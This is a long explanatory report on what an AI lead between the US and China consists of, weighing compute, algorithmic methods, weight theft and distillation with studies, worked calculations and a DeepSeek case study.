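# Compute, algorithmic secrets and model weights in US-China AI competition

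## What an AI lead consists of

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models in the world, and Chinese companies match them some months later. Since 2022 the American government has tried to preserve this lead mainly by restricting the sale of advanced computer chips to China. Some advisers think American companies should also guard their research methods and finished models far more closely than they do now, which costs money and slows research. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the lead consists of, and in particular on whether American companies are ahead because they own more and better chips or because they know how to get more out of them.

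### How a model is made and used

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers train a network on examples rather than programming its abilities by hand. A training program compares the network's guesses with the right answers and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections after each mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, divides this process into two main stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result with selected examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing but much more human labour. Below, "training" means both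 stages.

Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that the network has learned, which for a leading model runs to terabytes. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model to produce answers, which is called inference. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and an estimate of less than half a cent for some 750 words of inference. The total cost of inference becomes large when hundreds of millions of people use the model every week. The newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, also use far more inference per question than their predecessors.

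Compute is processing power, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Chips differ in performance, so comparing chip counts requires converting between types. Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, estimated in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to equal 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Developers use compute for experiments as well as for training and inference. Researchers test ideas on many small models before they commit to a large one, and Heim noted that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models. A developer short of chips therefore tests fewer ideas and trains a smaller final model.

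The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, released or not. The capability gap is the time, in months, by which one group's best model trails another's on the same tests. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the American lead in late 2026 at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. Such a figure covers only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out any that companies hold back. It also measures models' capabilities rather than the resources behind them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research institute, complains that commentators mistake resources for useful capabilities, and reports that nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

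### Putting better methods and more chips on one scale

Measuring how much of a lead comes from chips and how much from skill requires a common unit, and researchers have settled on compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain for improvements that developers add after the main training run. Suppose a plain model trained with 100 units of compute scores 60 on a test, and adding a new technique raises its score to 70. If a plain model would have needed 500 units to score 70, the gain is 500/100, or 5. In general, the gain is C′/C, where C is the compute actually used and C′ is the compute needed for the same performance without the technique. A method with a gain of 5 therefore reaches a given result with a fifth of the compute.

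One real example in their survey is Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain on those tests was above 20. The training in tool use took about a thousandth of the compute of the original training run. But a calculator doesn't help with most tasks, whereas a larger training run tends to improve a model generally. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test may be less useful than five times the compute.

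Effective compute is the physical compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If one company trains with 10 units of compute and last year's methods, while a rival has 4 units but methods three times as efficient, the rival has 12 units of effective compute to the first company's 10, and its model should be slightly better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out a weakness in this measure. Physical compute can be calculated from the hardware and how long it ran, but efficiency can only be measured against a chosen test, and the figure may change with the test.

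Both factors have grown fast. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, cites estimates that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. The physical compute in leading training runs has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute has risen roughly fifteenfold a year. At these rates, a developer with a fifth of the leader's effective compute would trail by roughly seven months (log 5 / log 15 of a year), and one with a sixteenth would trail by about a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, yet the gap on tests is little more than half a year. Part of the explanation may be that the ratio is between countries, and a country with few chips can still put a large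 share of them into one training run. Good methods or copying would have to explain the rest.

Chips and methods are not fully independent, although "effective compute" multiplies them as separate factors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used small models to compare the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that holds for other important methods, a thief with few chips gains less from a stolen method than its inventor did with more chips.

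### Four things a rival could acquire

A company that wants to close the gap can try to obtain chips, methods, trained models or just the models' outputs. These differ in how long the benefit lasts and in what else the company must already have to use them.

Chips give a developer a lasting and general ability, because the same hardware can train this year's model and the next one, run experiments, and serve customers in between. A rival can buy chips, make them, smuggle them, or rent time on them in someone else's data centre. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. The United States uses export controls, government rules on which chips, equipment or computing services companies may supply abroad, and a rule from that same month extended them to such renting. Money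 also limits a rival. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train or run models better. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a sentence that a researcher can memorize and take elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of such insights with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. A rival that learned of the technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made all its own later models much more usable. An insight therefore gives a rival a lasting ability to build better models. To benefit, the rival needs the compute, data and engineers to use the insight, and must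 do so before something better replaces it or everyone else finds it too.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a working model at once, without the expense of developing it. RAND lists only two further requirements for using it: chips for inference, and the model's architecture (the plan of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the file itself. The thief can also train the copy further and use it without the developer's monitoring. But the theft is a one-time gain, because the copy does not include the developer's later improvements, although the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A model good enough to do AI research would be a different case, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, because the thief could use it to develop its successor.

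Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Once weights are public, securing them serves no purpose. For developers who keep their weights private, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that the defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacks that the defences should likely stop |
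|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Operations by criminal hacking syndicates, and theft by the company's own employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

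RAND defines SL5 in weaker terms than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that developing the missing measures might take about five years.

Finally, model outputs are the answers a model gives its users, and a rival can collect millions of them without breaking into anything. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions of them. American companies object when competitors distill their models through accounts that hide who is asking. Davidson and colleagues estimate that learning from a teacher improves results on a range of tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute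 would, while using some 2.5 percent of the student's original training compute. The student imitates the teacher only partially, and does best on the kinds of questions the rival asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because it needs a teacher that already exists. It also needs a capable student, and therefore some chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says distillation probably explains only part of why Chinese models come so close to the frontier.

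### Three views of what matters most

One view is that compute decides who leads. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, argues that neither country can stay far ahead on know-how because methods constantly leak through published papers, departing staff and the models themselves. Chips do not spread this way, and the group estimated that the US had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, compared with 15 percent for China. It does not expect China's many engineers to make up the difference, because they also need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues similarly in *2028* (2026) that better methods multiply the effect of compute but do not replace it, and that they partly result from it, since a company with more chips can run more experiments.

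In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets were, or soon would be, the deciding factor in an AI lead. Until a few years earlier, AI researchers had published nearly everything, which he thought was why so many companies had fairly good models. The leading American companies had since stopped publishing, and he expected their methods to give them an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much compute, provided that nobody stole them. If he was right, stealing algorithmic insights would help China more than export controls hurt it. He was less worried about the theft of model weights in the near term than about their theft once models could do research themselves.

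Heim argues that how much AI a country can run matters more than whether it has the best single model. Writing in April 2025, he expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year and did not think this would settle much. A country with limited compute can still produce an excellent model, but it can't run many copies. If AI systems come to work as a kind of employee, a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many, and in his RAND commentary he says the American advantage lies in this capacity. He therefore disagrees with the other two views partly about which lead is worth having.

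The three views imply different outcomes. If compute decides, a Chinese developer that loses access to chips should fall behind even when it knows every American method. If secrets decide, a breakthrough that stays secret should open a gap that more chips cannot close. If Heim is right, the two countries' models could score alike on tests while one country runs many times more of them. Real cases are harder to interpret because chips, methods and copying usually arrive together, and a company that catches up seldom publishes a full account of how it did so. The value of protection also depends on how soon rivals would have found the same insight themselves. If they would have found it within a month, even perfect secrecy would have preserved the lead for only that month. Each case therefore raises two questions: what does it show about where the lead comes from, and what would protection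 have changed?

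## Studies that separate compute from algorithms

Leading AI companies rarely disclose how efficient their methods are, so outsiders have to infer it. They can compare many models' test scores with the compute used to train them, and attribute to better methods any improvement that compute doesn't explain. Or they can rebuild old and new methods and train small models with each. Neil Thompson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has published a study using each approach. Both suggest that compute matters more than methods, though the first result depends heavily on which models are included and the second on a long extrapolation.

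### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they recorded the developer, the release date, the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated compute with a standard approximation, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Then they fitted this equation:

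ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

On the left, y is a model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The formula converts it to log-odds, which spread out scores near 0 and 100 percent, where a large improvement adds only a few points. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is the model's training compute. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

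The other three terms stand for kinds of know-how. The period term, δ, depends only on which of three periods a model came out in, and measures what the whole field had learned by then. The developer term, ν, is the "secret sauce" of the title. It measures how much better a company's models score than small developers' models from the same period with the same compute. The last term, ε, is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

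Dividing any of these terms by β converts it into compute. For the last period, δ is 0.692, and 0.692 / 0.789 is 0.877. Shared methods therefore improved enough that a developer in early 2023 would have needed 10^0.877, or 7.5, times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. Over a little more than a year and a half, that is a three- to fourfold improvement per year.

The same conversion gives each company's efficiency relative to small developers. Microsoft's factor is 60.5 and Nvidia's is slightly higher, while that of the Chinese company DeepSeek is only 2.3. Leading American and Chinese developers are harder to compare. OpenAI's factor is about 10 and that of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, is 7, but the margin of error on OpenAI's is so wide that it may have no advantage over small developers. The estimated gap between OpenAI and Qwen also depends on the sample. OpenAI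 is about 1.5 times as efficient as Qwen across all 809 models, but about 24 times as efficient among the larger half of the major developers' models.

The developer term also includes more than methods. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as part of a company's secret sauce. A company that trains on text written by a stronger model will therefore appear to have better methods, although some of the compute behind its score went into the teacher. The term can also miss improvements in methods, because the equation gives each company one fixed efficiency for the whole period. A secret that a company discovered halfway through ends up largely in ε.

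That leftover term is large. After allowing for developer, date and compute, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient at turning compute into test scores as those at the 10th. Some models specialise in the skills that MMLU-Pro tests, some had better fine-tuning, and some came from experiments that happened to go well. If trial and error accounts for much of the spread, a rival that copies a company's general recipe can't count on matching the company's best results.

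Across all the models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores. The figure of 80 to 90 percent, which supports the view that chips decide who leads, applies to the frontier. Mertens and colleagues took the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided the difference in log-odds among the terms of the equation. They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15 percent.

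| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15 percent: Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technology | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the increase in compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. Compute's share of the top model's performance rose from 77 percent for Llama 2 to 88 percent for GPT-4.5. For small models, developers' own technology and shared methods contributed about equally, and together they reduced the compute needed for roughly the same score by a factor of 50. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute, and that secret methods mainly help developers make small models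 with less compute.

### How far the frontier result carries

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, and relied on the same site for 15 other models. When they left out all 16, DeepSeek V3 became the best model of the last period. Compute was still the largest contributor, but it added only about twice as much as shared methods (1.5 against 0.7), compared with four times as much when GPT-4.5 was included.

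The result also depends on using Llama 2 as the starting point. GPT-4 came out four months earlier, in March 2023, and was clearly better, so the comparison starts well below the frontier. This helps explain why compute appears to grow nearly 5,000-fold between the two models compared. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-run growth rate of four to five times a year, which would have increased compute about tenfold over the same 19 months. In the MIT equation, a tenfold increase adds 0.79 to the log-odds, only slightly more than the 0.69 from shared methods, so on this reading compute and methods contributed about equally.

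The result is also hard to apply to the United States and China because it describes how the frontier rose over time, whereas a lead is a difference between two developers at the same time. Suppose one developer has ten times the compute of the other and methods 4.6 times as efficient, which is the ratio between the estimates for OpenAI and DeepSeek. Compute then adds 0.79 to the leader's log-odds and methods add 0.52, so compute explains about 60 percent of the gap. The estimates are too rough to measure the real gap, but compute can account for most of the frontier's rise and still explain a much smaller share of the gap between two rivals.

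Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a higher estimate for methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. To estimate k, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation differ in size but share the same methods, so compute should explain the differences in their capability. The average value of k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

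The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, so better methods would account for slightly more than half of the progress. But the three Llama generations gave quite different values of k, so the estimates range from no improvement in methods to a 50-fold gain each year. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from this calculation, so their estimate is less vulnerable to the problem of teacher models.

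Reasoning models explain part of the disagreement. Every model that advanced Epoch AI's frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but Mertens and colleagues excluded such models from the MIT regression because they had no data on the compute used while answering. When they added ten back, compute was still the biggest factor at the frontier, but it was less dominant. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The MIT regression is best used as evidence about the period before reasoning models, because it leaves out the most valuable new method of the following year.

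### Where the older gains came from

The estimate that methods improve about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They analysed hundreds of published models and concluded that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions that produced this gain.

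The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a modern model at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave 21.7, but the gains overlapped, and a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Published estimates for three inventions they did not test raised the total to about 76. These estimates were roughly 2 for "mixture of experts", which divides a network into specialised parts and uses only a few at a time, 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

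The ablations used very small models, and the missing gains might appear only in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing LSTMs with transformers and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They fitted a curve to each family of models and extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352 at that scale.

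The other large gain came from a better way to divide a compute budget between a bigger network and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any increase on a bigger network. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. The two rules give similar results at the small scales Kaplan's team tested but diverge as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that by 2023 switching to the second rule gave a 3.7-fold gain, assuming developers had followed the first rule before switching.

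All the changes whose value does not depend on scale contribute another factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. Because these gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360). The older figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the reconstructed total, but it may be too high. Large training runs also tend to use the newest methods, so the effects of scale and methods are hard to separate statistically. One critic, Parker Whitfill, thinks that correcting for this could reduce the older figure about tenfold.

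The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, whereas Llama 2 70B has 70 billion. The factor of 352 therefore comes from extrapolating two curves far beyond the models trained for the study, and a small error in either slope would change it a great deal. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the reconstructed gain even if the difference between the slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller than measured. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made their LSTMs scale better. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with size than it does for how large that advantage has become.

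The two biggest gains in the reconstruction did not stay secret for long, because Google published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. The average rate of improvement is also a poor guide to what a developer would gain by stealing methods today. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs of the same compute grows by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A Chinese developer that already uses transformers can benefit from this growing advantage over LSTMs only by buying more chips. The value of stealing a rival's methods depends on what the rival knows beyond current public practice, which no study of published models can measure.

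### Why a stolen method may be worth less to a smaller developer

When a method's benefit depends on scale, its compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of compute used. Gundlach and colleagues write this gain as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C / f(C) units of compute gives the same result as training with the old method on C units. If f is constant, a developer that steals the method gets the same multiple as its inventor, but if f rises with C, the developer with the larger training run gets a larger multiple.

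Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might be worth a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. If the benefit grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer with a tenth of the larger budget would get a factor of about 3.1. Even if it copied the leader's method exactly, it would fall further behind than its shortage of chips alone would imply.

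The effect is modest for rivals whose training runs differ by a factor of ten, and much larger for a small group that steals methods designed for runs a thousand times the size of its own. It shrinks as that group acquires more chips. Some valuable methods do not show this effect. Most of the components in the ablations gave about the same benefit at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a smaller developer could expect to get their full value.

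### Whether finding methods takes chips

Anthropic argues that a company needs compute to invent methods rather than steal them, and that the advantage of having more compute will compound as models take over more of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it wants tighter export controls on its Chinese competitors, but companies' spending supports it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies show similar proportions.

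Published research suggests that many algorithmic inventions need relatively little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training methods used for two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out how much compute the original inventors had used in their reported experiments. About half of the methods would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, or on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The transformer came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival countries.

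His figures leave out failed experiments, the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models, and any methods that closed companies kept secret. Among methods that needed substantial training, the compute used in the experiments also grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the typical new method in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s to develop, which would be a small order for a large Chinese company but far more than eight chips.

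The transformer shows how both sides can be partly right. It took little compute to invent, but in the MIT reconstruction most of its value appears only at large scale. A researcher with few chips might have a comparable idea today, see little or no benefit in a small experiment, and drop it. A company with more compute can test promising ideas at the scale where they would matter and find out which are worth keeping. Economists have tried to estimate how far researchers can make up for missing compute, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

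How much algorithmic research depends on compute affects the value of secrecy, a point Anthropic does not discuss. Secrets that rivals can easily rediscover are not worth much protection, but if finding them takes thousands of chips and many failed attempts, stealing a method saves the thief that compute. A country with few chips therefore has more to gain from espionage if research depends heavily on chips.

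### Faster progress behind closed doors

Both MIT studies look at older methods, and neither covers what companies have since learned and kept private. OpenAI released some data on this in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper gives the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. On a collection of OpenAI's own computer code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

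Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Steadily growing compute would normally have flattened the line instead, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

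Better unpublished methods are an obvious explanation for the acceleration, but a jump in compute could also have contributed. OpenAI credits mostly its long-term investments in research and compute, and automation less, but doesn't say how much research and compute each contributed. An outsider would need to know each model's training compute to separate the two. The measurement may also be flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during the period, which can shift the loss, and that the set of test code is small, though he thinks the acceleration is probably real.

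Loss also doesn't reflect any work done after pre-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to OpenAI, warned of this and included Anthropic's own loss curve. (This is the Jared Kaplan of the 2020 scaling rule, now Anthropic's chief science officer.) According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index of general capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 must therefore have come from reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. That work also takes compute, so the whole improvement can't be credited to methods.

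Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The MIT regression puts GPT-4.5 at about 40 times that threshold, although GPT-4.5 is much weaker than those Claude models. Either methods improved enormously in about a year, or the estimate for GPT-4.5 is far too high. Both possibilities weaken the claim that compute explains nearly 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

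Neither company's data show how much of this progress rivals could have made on their own, but they make it risky to assume that secrets are still worth as little as they seemed to be in models from before March 2025.

### Turning multiples into months

The earlier calculation, which converted a deficit in effective compute into months, can also show how much of a lead comes from methods. Suppose, purely for illustration, that effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, with a factor of 4 from chips and a factor of 3 from methods. A follower that grows at the same pace and knows all of the leader's methods, but has a tenth of its compute, will reach the leader's present position after log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

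If the follower's methods are also a year out of date, they are a third as efficient as the leader's. The follower's total deficit is then 10 × 3 = 30, which puts it log 30 / log 12 = 1.37 years, or about 16 months, behind. If all of the leader's methods leaked, the deficit would return to 10 and the gap would shrink by about 5 months. Each month by which the follower's methods trail the leader's adds 0.44 months to the gap (log 3 / log 12), so if Chinese researchers would have discovered the same things within three months anyway, secrecy adds less than six weeks to the gap.

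The result depends on how fast methods improve, and Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of that rate. Gundlach and colleagues' work implies about 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at frontier scale. The older estimate is threefold, the one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is sixfold, and a 2026 estimate that includes post-training is tenfold. The table holds compute growth at fourfold a year.

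| Yearly gain from methods | Lead with a 10-fold compute deficit | Lead if methods are also a year behind | Saved by a complete leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 12 months | 17 months | 5 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 16 months | 5 months |
| 6-fold | 9 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 15 months | 7 months |

The total lead is similar in every row, but its source changes. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, most of the lead comes from chips. If they improve tenfold, chips and methods contribute equally, because a year's progress in methods is then worth as much as the whole compute deficit. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how fast methods improve, which is disputed.

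A leak is less useful to a follower with less compute if the leaked methods work better at larger scale. In the earlier case where methods improve threefold a year, the last year's methods might triple efficiency at the leader's scale but only double it for a follower with a tenth of the compute. After a complete leak, the follower's remaining deficit would then be 10 × 3/2 = 15, or about 13 months. The leak would save it about 3 months, compared with 5 if the methods worked equally well at both scales. With the milder decline in Davidson's invented example, it would save about 4. The follower can recover the difference later by adding chips, but if its compute grows fourfold a year, it needs about 20 months to reach the leader's present scale, and by then the methods may be out of date.

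The calculation assumes that the follower can immediately use what it learns. It also treats the leak as a single event, after which the follower would begin to fall behind again unless it kept receiving new methods or started inventing them as fast as the leader.

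## DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, China, released two models about a month apart that came close to the best American models on public tests. V3, a general language model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, came out in December 2024. R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek said training V3 cost $5.6 million, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

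DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before any American restrictions, and set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023.

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, but the rule still allowed the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with it. The H800 calculates as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the Commerce Department recognised the mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to ban the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips. If the ban had come sooner, the company might have had to use Nvidia's H20, which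 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed.

### Getting more out of each chip

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for each token. In most layers, each token goes to one part of the network, or "expert", that all tokens share and to 8 of 256 others. A router picks those 8 by scoring how well each expert suits the token. Training compute depends on the weights in use, and the standard approximation is 6 operations per weight per token. For 37 billion weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using every weight for every token would have taken about 18 times as much compute.

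The design wastes chips if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others then sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on giving each expert a small bonus that affects only whether the router chooses it. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

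V3's second saving is in attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. A model normally stores two long lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, these can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version instead. If h is the list of numbers that represents a token, V3 keeps a much shorter list, c = W₁h, and recovers the keys as W₂c and the values as W₃c, using weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ learned in training. Patel and colleagues estimate that this reduces the memory needed by about 93 percent. The compression mainly makes inference cheaper, since each conversation needs less hardware.

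DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and are faster to multiply. It presented this as the first demonstration that such low precision works in an extremely large model. But Patel and colleagues write that leading American laboratories had already been training this way for some time. If they are right, DeepSeek worked out a useful method that the American laboratories had kept secret.

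Moving data between chips was harder, because a token's experts are usually on different chips and the H800's direct links run at less than half the speed of the H100's. Epoch AI estimated that, without clever engineering, this traffic alone could have taken longer than the entire 55-day training run. DeepSeek moved much of the data while the chips were calculating, and steered tokens towards experts that were close together. Even so, the chips reached only about 23 percent of their maximum speed.

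Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much training compute as V3 but scored well below it. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's newer design and possibly to better data.

### Rewarding correct answers

R1 is the pre-trained version of V3 with further training, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. The training used problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result and coding tasks with a set of tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but no reward for the quality of the reasoning.

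The training program then scored each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. If 4 attempts are correct, and ignoring the reward for format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one step can change the model. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems. An older method trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. The newer method doesn't need that network because it compares attempts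 with one another.

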